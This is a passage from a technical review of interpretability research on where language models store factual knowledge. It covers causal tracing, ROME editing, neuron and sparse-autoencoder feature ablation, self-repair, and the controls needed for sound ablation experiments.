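Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this test. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first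 vaccine. Editing through knowledge neurons barely worked on the same test, with a success rate of 28.7% compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

ROME's edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the causal tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that those MLP layers store the facts.

### From the subject's name to the answer

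Tracing shows which activations matter, but little about how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each. They blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier.

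They also applied the unembedding matrix to the vector at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens came from a list of words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they instead used only the average of the subject's token embeddings, the figure for GPT-2 XL was about 4%. They then zeroed MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time and found that early MLP layers account for most of the difference.

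In their account, early MLP layers first enrich the subject's last token with many attributes. Information about the relation then moves to the final position, and attention heads in upper layers extract the attribute that matches the relation. They saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. The heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes in their weights, so this account places some factual content in attention, even though it gives the MLP layers a central role.

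In *Fact Finding*, the Google DeepMind study of facts about athletes in Pythia 2.8B, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the enrichment stage neuron by neuron. They placed the lookup in MLP layers 2 to 6 of 32, well below the middle.

They first hypothesised that certain neurons detect "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and directly output everything the model has memorised about him. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team replaced each neuron's activation in turn and measured the effect on several of these facts, but found little correlation between a neuron's effects on different facts. They also patched individual connections between MLP layers and found that the layers depend on one another's output, which rules out a single-step lookup.

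Under a second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", the first few MLP layers turn each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers match to a sport. This would keep the model from linking a made-up "Michael Duncan" to basketball just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played it. In support of the hypothesis, the vector for "Michael Jordan" had a large component that the averages for other Michaels and other Jordans did not predict. But a pure code would contain no information about the sport, and a probe for the sport kept getting more accurate through layers 2 to 4, where the coding was supposed to happen. The team rejected the strong form of the hypothesis and could neither prove nor refute weaker ones. They found a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players, but it also responded to other text about sport.

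They concluded that several MLP layers perform the lookup together, and they could not narrow it down to particular neurons or even to one layer. In hindsight they did not find this surprising, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model recall that George Brett plays baseball. With no shared pattern to learn, training need not produce a tidy mechanism. They recommended treating the lookup as a black box and using probes and sparse autoencoders to study how the model represents facts after it.

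### Does tracing predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, and ROME works by overwriting the fact there, then ROME should work best at the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact.

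They used GPT-J and 652 facts that it completes correctly. Editors usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but many of the facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, the researchers applied ROME separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

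rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

They measured the tracing effect on a similar scale, as the fraction of the lost probability that restoration recovers. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so a restoration that raised it to about 46% would count as one half. Each restoration covered the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. The tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction once the edited layer is known.

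The variance figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the traces to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that last layer. But the finding held for rephrased prompts, for similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. The researchers also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, adding the trace explained at most 3.2 further percentage points of the variance. The clearest positive relationship came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject.

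Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information about the answer, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition at one layer can override the contributions of several others. In a later comment on *Fact Finding*, Nanda similarly describes ROME as inserting a louder fact that drowns out the old one. If retrieval is also redundant, as Hochman and colleagues argue, there may be no single layer for an edit to target.

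This reply defends tracing but weakens the evidence from editing. If ROME can override a fact from a layer that does not store it, then its success at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before the edit. The conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact fits these results better. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

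### Grammar in the same neurons

A different objection is that the methods also localise things that are not facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to a grammatical choice, between "this" and "these" before a noun. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the grammatical patterns were about as concentrated as the factual ones.

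Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can precede a singular noun but more often appears before plurals, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together. Suppressing these neurons changed BERT's choice between singular and plural forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token use rather than knowledge.

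They made a similar case against ROME. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still produced "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Some of these findings bear more on whether "knowledge" is the right word than on where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately and that changing both takes two edits. An association that works in only one direction could still sit in a middle MLP layer. The grammar result is a bigger problem for the claim about location, because it means that a few influential neurons in the upper layers are not a sign of a special store for facts. Niu and colleagues also found that causal traces for grammar and for many individual facts lacked the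 pattern of MLP layers being active at the subject and attention at the end. An average over 1,000 facts can show that pattern clearly even if many of the facts do not follow it.

### Other families of models

Most of this work used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly answered facts for each. Restoring clean activations at the last token of the subject had the largest effect in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 3.2 1B, but in early attention layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

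They then took the layer with the most concentrated effect in each type of component, held its output to the corrupted version, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared. This test gave a different picture:

| Model | Component that stood out when restored | Effect lost without attention layer | Effect lost without MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
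| LLaMA 3.2 1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP layers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so they also zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still related to the subject. They consider this test more reliable. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention caused a large drop in that count.

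Such a drop could also occur if early attention only joins the parts of a name, as it seems to do in Pythia. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with one-token subjects, which have no parts to join, and early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models. This makes the simpler explanation less likely, although they did not report the blocking test for such subjects. The families are also less uniform than the table suggests. LLaMA 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the blocking test, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

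The original claim remains a common starting point. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) cite it as their reason for looking for factual signals in MLP layers. They zeroed the MLP outputs in a sliding window of layers and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. It fell most at layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B, though the effect was more spread out in Qwen. Zeroing the same windows had almost no effect on function words, so the fall was not simply due to a general loss of ability. Choe and colleagues had found the critical effects in much earlier layers of related models, but they intervened at the subject's last token, whereas Ryu and colleagues intervened at the step that produces the answer.

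## What ablating a feature can and cannot show

Zeroing the output of a whole MLP layer, as Ryu and colleagues did, removes everything the layer adds. Sparse autoencoders allow a finer cut. A researcher can remove only the features that are active on "Angela Merkel", leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the model still answers "German". If it doesn't, the natural inference is this:

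*Ablating this layer's features destroys the answer, so this layer stores the fact.*

Ablating a layer's fact features in Gemma 2 can impair the model's recall of a fact even if the fact is not stored in that layer. A layer can also store a fact even though ablating its features has no effect.

### Carried content and written content

Suppose MLP layer 5 adds a "speaks German" direction at the position of "Merkel", and an attention head in layer 13 copies it to the end of the prompt. The direction stays in the residual stream between those layers, so removing it at that position destroys the answer equally at any layer from 5 to 12. A plot of the damage by layer would show a plateau across those layers. Only the start and end of the plateau indicate which layer wrote the fact and which layer uses it, and a researcher with a single SAE at layer 12 cannot see either one.

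SAEs at neighbouring layers find much the same directions. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared features layer by layer in Gemma 2 2B. About 83% of layer 0 features had no match in layer 1, but in later layers fewer than 5% lacked a match in the next layer. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

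One way to look for carrying is to train a single SAE on all layers, so that the same feature can be active at several of them. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this for Pythia models, treating the residual stream at each layer as a separate training example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards. For each feature j and token t, they worked out what share of the feature's activity fell at each layer ℓ:

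P(ℓ | t, j) = f_j(t, ℓ) / (f_j(t, 0) + f_j(t, 1) + …)

Over 10 million tokens, the spread of activity across layers within individual features made up 54% to 86% of the total variance, and this share grew with model size. A typical feature is therefore active at many different layers. On any one token, however, the variance across layers was only about 1% of the feature's overall variance, so the feature was active almost entirely at one layer.

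This was a surprise, because the activations at adjacent layers were similar, especially in larger models. One possible reason is that the SAE kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a direction that stays the same size can drop out as later layers add larger ones. Directions may also drift from layer to layer, although correcting for this with a separate linear map at each layer did not clearly change the result. A feature that first becomes active at layer 12 is therefore weak evidence that layer 12 added anything, because the feature may be a new form of something that layer 5 added.

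Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to separate the two kinds of content before training the SAE. In Pythia 1.4B they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. For each pair of neighbours on that list, they fitted a matrix A and a constant c that predict the later activation from the earlier one, then trained the later SAE only on what the prediction missed:

r(12) = h(12) − (A h(6) + c)

The predictions captured a large share of the later activations. Ordinary SAEs use features to relearn that share at every layer. The "residualised" SAEs had less duplication. With 80 active features, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE fell from 0.222 to 0.189.

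Features of r(12) are better candidates for newly written content, but layer 6 may not have held everything that can be predicted from it. If layers 7 to 12 look up "German" from Merkel's identity, and a linear map could have done the same, the subtraction removes "German" even though those later layers added it. Residualised features also did worse than ordinary ones on most versions of a test of ablating one unwanted attribute while keeping the rest. Poduval and colleagues suggest that ablating residualised features jointly can remove useful signal too.

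### Second routes and self-repair

Ablation can also miss the role of redundant layers. If layers 5 and 9 can each supply the answer "German", the model loses that answer only when both are ablated, so a researcher who ablates one layer at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Ablating pairs of layers distinguishes this case from carrying. Let D(5) be the fall in the answer's probability after ablation at layer 5, D(9) the fall after ablation at layer 9, and D(5, 9) the fall after both:

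interaction = D(5, 9) − D(5) − D(9)

With made-up numbers, for an answer that starts at a probability of 0.80:

| Situation | D(5) | D(9) | D(5, 9) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, written at 5 and carried past 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Two copies, either one sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| Two partial contributions that add up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The top row assumes ablation in the residual stream, while the row for two copies assumes ablation in the layers' own outputs. By layer 9 the residual stream contains both copies, and if they share a direction, ablating that direction there removes both. Residual-stream ablation can therefore hide the kind of redundancy that Hochman and colleagues describe for facts.

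Poduval and colleagues computed the same quantity for a milder intervention, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions and measuring the rise in prediction loss. For ordinary SAEs at the four Pythia layers, the interaction was strongly negative, especially with few active features, meaning that replacing all four layers together raised the loss much less than the sum of the four separate replacements. Carrying would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how bad the predictions can get. With residualised SAEs and at least 80 active features, the interaction was much closer to zero.

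A second route to the answer may also become important only after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit when one applies the unembedding to it. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also disrupts later layers that depend on the missing output. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

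This happened because later layers changed their outputs. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Some later MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network, so its training had not directly prepared it to work with parts missing.

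Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head, so no fixed correction could recover a head's true contribution from its ablation score.

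Part of this repair involves no other head or MLP layer. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by its own size, a step called normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

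Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale has restored more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

### The part of the activation that the SAE misses

The simplest way to ablate features with an SAE is to encode the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decode, and let the model continue from the result. This removes the features and also discards the reconstruction error e.

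Suppose the model gives "German" a probability of 0.80. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with every feature still in place, lowers the probability to 0.50. Ablating the Merkel features as well lowers it to 0.20. That is a drop of (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 75%, from the original model. But the reconstruction alone caused half of that drop, so it is the fair baseline for the ablation. Measured against it, the drop is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50, or 60%.

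The distortion also varies by layer, because some SAEs reconstruct their layer better than others. If the SAE at layer 12 is worse than its neighbours, a plot of performance drops that include this distortion will peak at layer 12 even if the fact features matter equally at every layer.

A better remedy is to leave the error in place and subtract only the chosen features:

h′ = h − Σ f_i d_i (summed over the ablated features)

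The simple method gives h − e − Σ f_i d_i, and h′ differs only in keeping e. With no features on the list, h′ equals h and the model behaves as usual, so the original 0.80 is again the right baseline. Cho and colleagues ablate single features this way.

If the features capture only part of what the model uses to recall a fact, ablating them while keeping the reconstruction error e leaves the rest in e, which can contain traces of the training data. The ablation may then have a small effect because the SAE missed the content, even if the layer contains it.

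Errors also build up when researchers intervene at several layers, because each later SAE receives an activation that the earlier replacements have altered. Poduval and colleagues replaced activations at four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions. Ordinary SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37, and residualised SAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. When each residualised SAE instead received the activation from an undisturbed run, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. The error-preserving formula avoids most of this problem, but after an ablation at layer 5, researchers can still take the strengths f_i at layer 9 from either the disturbed run or a clean one, and they should state which they used.

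### Compared with which other features?

Removing anything from an activation may change the output, so an ablation needs a comparison, usually with ablating random features from the same SAE. Cho and colleagues made this comparison at every layer of several models, using features that respond to a single token and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". These features represent something simpler than a fact, but it is clear that ablating a "Manhattan" feature should lower the logit of "Manhattan".

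They recorded activations on 4,096 passages of web text and subtracted each feature wherever it was active. As controls, they subtracted random features from the same SAE whose average strength was within a factor of two of the original feature's. A layer passed if subtracting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than subtracting the controls did, after a correction for testing many layers. They used two families of SAEs on each of two Gemma models. One was Gemma Scope, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature strengths across a batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each activation.

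| Model | SAE family | Layers that passed | Mean logit change, earliest quarter of layers | Mean logit change, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 |

On Gemma 3 1B, the map of which layers matter depends heavily on the choice of SAE. Layers 11 to 13 all failed the test with Gemma Scope and passed it with BatchTopK. At layer 11, the p-value was 0.485 with Gemma Scope and about 10⁻¹¹ with BatchTopK, even though the Gemma Scope test included more single-token features (144 against 50). Someone with only the Gemma Scope result might report that the model handles token identity at nine scattered layers.

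The results for Gemma 2 2B look more consistent, but the layer profile still depends on the statistic. Ranking layers by p-value puts the peak at layer 25 with Gemma Scope and at layer 9 with BatchTopK. Ranking them by effect size shows the damage rising towards the late layers with both. Effect size is the better basis for a layer profile because p-values depend partly on how many features a layer contributes, and BatchTopK had 318 single-token features at layer 9.

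The size of an ablation's effect can be a poor guide to where a model first has a piece of information. The model receives a token's identity at its input, yet ablating single-token features did 13 to 30 times more damage in the last quarter of Gemma 2 2B than in the first. Geometry could explain much of this difference. The features were selected because they point along a token's embedding, and Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A feature that points along the embedding of "Manhattan" therefore also raises that token's logit directly, and near the output few layers are left to alter that contribution. Early ablations did less to the final logit but disturbed the layers between the ablation and the output 4 to 16 times more. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, with a third family of SAEs, the largest effect on the logit was at layer 1.

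Random features are also a weak control. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, ablating them had almost no effect on the token in question, so the team also tested controls whose directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the single-token features lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, and ablating these closer controls lowered it by 1.32. More than two-thirds of an effect that had looked specific in the comparison with random features therefore also occurred with features that merely pointed in a somewhat similar direction. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine such tests.

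*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares features whose directions raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens with control features that have no such group. Each feature was paired with a control of the same size, from the same layer and active at the same position. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the chosen feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence that the chosen features affect the tokens they point towards, at least on the prompts tested, which were those that activate the features most.

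For the Merkel prompt, a fair control would be to ablate features that activate equally strongly on her name but concern something else, such as the office she held. It would also help to check the model's other answers about her. If ablating the "speaks German" features also stops the model from answering that Merkel was a politician, those features probably identify her instead of storing one fact about her.

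### Zero, the mean, or another prompt

An ablation has to put something in place of the strength it removes. In general,

h′ = h − Σ (f_i − c_i) d_i

where c_i is zero for zero ablation, the feature's average strength for mean ablation, and its strength on another prompt for what researchers call resample ablation.

The choice between replacing an output with zero and replacing it with its average (mean ablation) matters most for heads and whole layers, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero in normal use. In an experiment posted on a research forum, an independent researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. The researcher found the feature most specific to induction, a simple copying skill in which the model predicts "B" after a text containing "A B … A", and looked for the attention head that drives it. Zeroing head 3 of that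 layer cut the feature's strength by 57%, which suggested a clear link between the two, but replacing the head's output with its average over the same prompts raised the feature's strength by 7%. With mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's strength by more than about 14%.

The two methods sometimes agree. When the researcher ablated head 6, a related feature fell by about 30% under both. But zeroing can cause effects of its own, partly through normalisation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where it mattered most. They found that ablating it triggered the scaling-up described above on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

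SAE features are less exposed to this problem because they are zero on most text. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, its average over all text is also close to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation give nearly the same result. They differ more when the average is taken over similar prompts. If a "German speaker" feature has strength 10 on Merkel and averages 6 over a set of prompts about Germans, zero ablation subtracts 10 units and mean ablation only 4. Mean ablation therefore shows the effect of removing only what is particular to Merkel, whereas zero ablation shows the effect of removing the whole feature.

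The forum experiment also ablated groups of features and measured how far the model's accuracy at copying fell, from a starting point of about 58%:

| Induction features ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Fall per additional feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Ablating 50 random features lowered the score by less than one point, so the effect of ablating the top 50 is real. But ablating the top five produces only about a quarter of that effect, and even ablating all 50 leaves most of the skill intact. Reporting the result for only one group size could make the skill look either concentrated or negligible. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the experiment covers one model and one layer, and it compared zero with mean ablation only for heads.

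### Features that depend on the SAE

All these tests rely on two unsafe assumptions: that a feature labelled "speaks German" is active whenever the model represents that property, and that its direction represents nothing else.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short". The SAE also has a feature for the word "short". Because "short" always begins with S, the SAE can build some of the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leave the general one off, so that one active feature represents both the word and its first letter. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, which compensated. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short",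 ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it had little effect.

They call this absorption, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested. They also reproduced it in an artificial dataset with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. Facts have this structure, since everything true of Merkel accompanies every mention of her. A "Merkel" feature could absorb "speaks German", and ablating the general "speaks German" feature would then leave the answer unchanged. If absorption happens at layer 8 but not at layer 9, the fact will seem to first appear at layer 9.

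The number of features the SAE allows to be active also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data in which 11 features out of 50 are active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active features learned the true ones, but an SAE limited to 5 active features blended those that tend to occur together. Training favoured this blending because it lowered the squared error to 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same limit. On Gemma 2 2B, their measures suggested allowing about 200 active features, but many public SAEs allow fewer than 100. Ablating one feature of such an SAE may remove parts of several related concepts, so ablating "Merkel" could also remove some of "Germany".

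The SAE's sparsity setting also changes the measured effect of an ablation. Cho and colleagues tested four TopK SAEs of equal width on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Ablating a single-token feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.152 in the SAE with 25 active features, but by only 0.036 in the one with 100. The model and layer were the same, so a comparison between layers can show a fourfold difference solely because their SAEs differ in sparsity.

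Even with identical settings, SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this affects ablation in vision models. Li matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one by how closely their directions aligned. A pair passed if the effects of ablating each feature on the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first feature's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width. No pair passed when the second SAE's directions were random, so the matches were not accidental. Language models may behave differently, but results also varied by seed in the forum experiment. Ablating the top 50 induction features gave falls of 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points in three SAEs trained from different seeds. The individual features differed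 between runs, though each run's top five included one with the same description.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's after 5 million tokens. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't mean that another SAE would contain the same "Merkel" feature.

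A clear label on a feature doesn't show that the model has stored a fact there either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A model with random weights has stored no facts, but an SAE could still find a clear "Merkel" feature at layer 12, because random layers preserve information about which word was in the input.

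*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result for the SAE itself. When parts of the SAE stayed frozen at random values, its five best features for detecting a concept did only 3% to 8% worse than those of a fully trained SAE. Ablation is a harder test than either of these because a feature has to affect the right output as well as look meaningful.

### What a sound ablation establishes

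A careful ablation can show that later parts of the network use content along the ablated directions, at a given layer and token position and on the tested prompts. It can also show that removing this content hurts the answer more than removing other content of similar size. This is the disturbance sense of "stored". The ablation does not identify which earlier layer wrote the content, or show that any layer's weights encode it. An ablation that has no effect shows even less, because the fact may reach the output by a second route, or be carried by the reconstruction error or another feature.

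These controls make an ablation experiment on memorised facts or passages more convincing:

- Ablate features in the outputs of MLP and attention layers as well as in the residual stream, to separate writing from carrying.
- Ablate layers together as well as one at a time, to detect second routes.
- Keep the reconstruction error in place, or measure the drop from the plain reconstruction.
- Compare with features of similar strength at the same layer and position, including some that point in a similar direction.
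- Try mean or resample ablation as well as zero.
- Show the effect for several numbers of features.
- Repeat the test with an SAE from another seed or family, at a similar sparsity.
- Check that unrelated facts and ordinary text survive.

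## Facts about people and cities: features compared with neurons

Two studies compared features with neurons on ordinary facts and reached opposite conclusions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, found that ablating features damages a model's recall of facts far more than ablating neurons does. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, found features no better than neurons, and mostly worse, at separating two facts about the same city. The studies used different models and tests, and used "neuron" to mean different things.

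### Ablating the features behind a fact

Chen and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a collection of prompts that states each fact in several wordings. They kept 36 relations, with prompts such as "Heaton Park is located in" (Manchester) and "The native language of Francis Ponge is" (French). They chose Gemma 2 2B and 9B because Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer of both models. In each layer they examined the residual stream after attention, the MLP neuron activations, and the residual stream after the MLP. They call features from the last of these "post-MLP features", although these features describe everything added to the residual stream so far, not only the MLP's latest output.

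To decide which features belong to a fact, they ran the prompt and compared feature strengths across the entire model. If f(ℓ, p) is the strength of feature number p at layer ℓ, they kept every feature with

f(ℓ, p) > 0.3 × (the largest strength of any feature at any layer)

They then set those features to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining ones, and let the model continue from the rebuilt version. With P_b as the probability of the right answer before ablation and P_a as the probability after it, their measure is

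ΔProb = (P_b − P_a) / P_b

A ΔProb of 0.85 means that the model lost 85% of the probability it had given to "Manchester". For comparison, neurons were found with a refined version of the search for knowledge neurons, and their activations were set to zero directly.

Ablating the post-MLP features gave a ΔProb of about 0.85. This was roughly 10% higher than for features of the MLP activations and 1.9 times as high as for neurons, which implies about 0.45 for neurons. Chen and colleagues also removed features one at a time, strongest first, on five random samples of 300 facts. Removing a single post-MLP feature gave a ΔProb of about 0.6, three times the effect of removing a single neuron. At face value, one direction accounts for more than half of the probability the model assigns to a typical fact.

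The selection rules favoured the neurons, because the search picks neurons for their influence on the right answer, while a feature only had to be strongly active. But a residual-stream feature has a different advantage over a neuron, because it can combine contributions from several layers. Suppose eight MLP layers each contain a neuron that adds a little in the direction of "Manchester". Ablating one neuron leaves seven contributions in place, whereas ablating the "Manchester" feature in a late layer removes all eight. The feature's larger effect would show that the contributions share a direction, but not whether one layer holds the fact. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison, because they describe the same neurons at the same layer. Ablating these features also did much more damage than ablating the neurons, though each feature still combines many neurons.

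### The missing baseline

The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues did not keep the reconstruction error when they ablated features. They took P_b from the unmodified model and P_a from one running on reconstructed activations, so the measured effect of the ablation includes the effect of removing the error.

It is easy to work out how much this could matter. Let r be the share of the original probability that survives plain reconstruction with every feature in place. Since ablation leaves about 0.15 of the original, the effect of the features themselves is roughly

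1 − 0.15 / r

| Share surviving plain reconstruction (r) | Effect of ablating the features |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.27 | about 45%, the same as for neurons |
| 0.20 | 25% |

Features would lose their advantage over neurons if reconstruction alone removed a little under three quarters of the probability. The single-feature result, where 0.4 of the probability remains, is more fragile. If reconstruction removed half of the probability, the feature's own effect would be 20%, no more than a single neuron's.

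Chen and colleagues do not report r, but there is reason to expect it to be low. The procedure in their appendix rebuilds the activation as W_encᵀ f, using the transposed encoder and no bias. A Gemma Scope SAE has a separate decoder matrix and a bias, and nothing in its training makes the transposed encoder a good substitute for the decoder, so the rebuilt vector could have the wrong direction and length.

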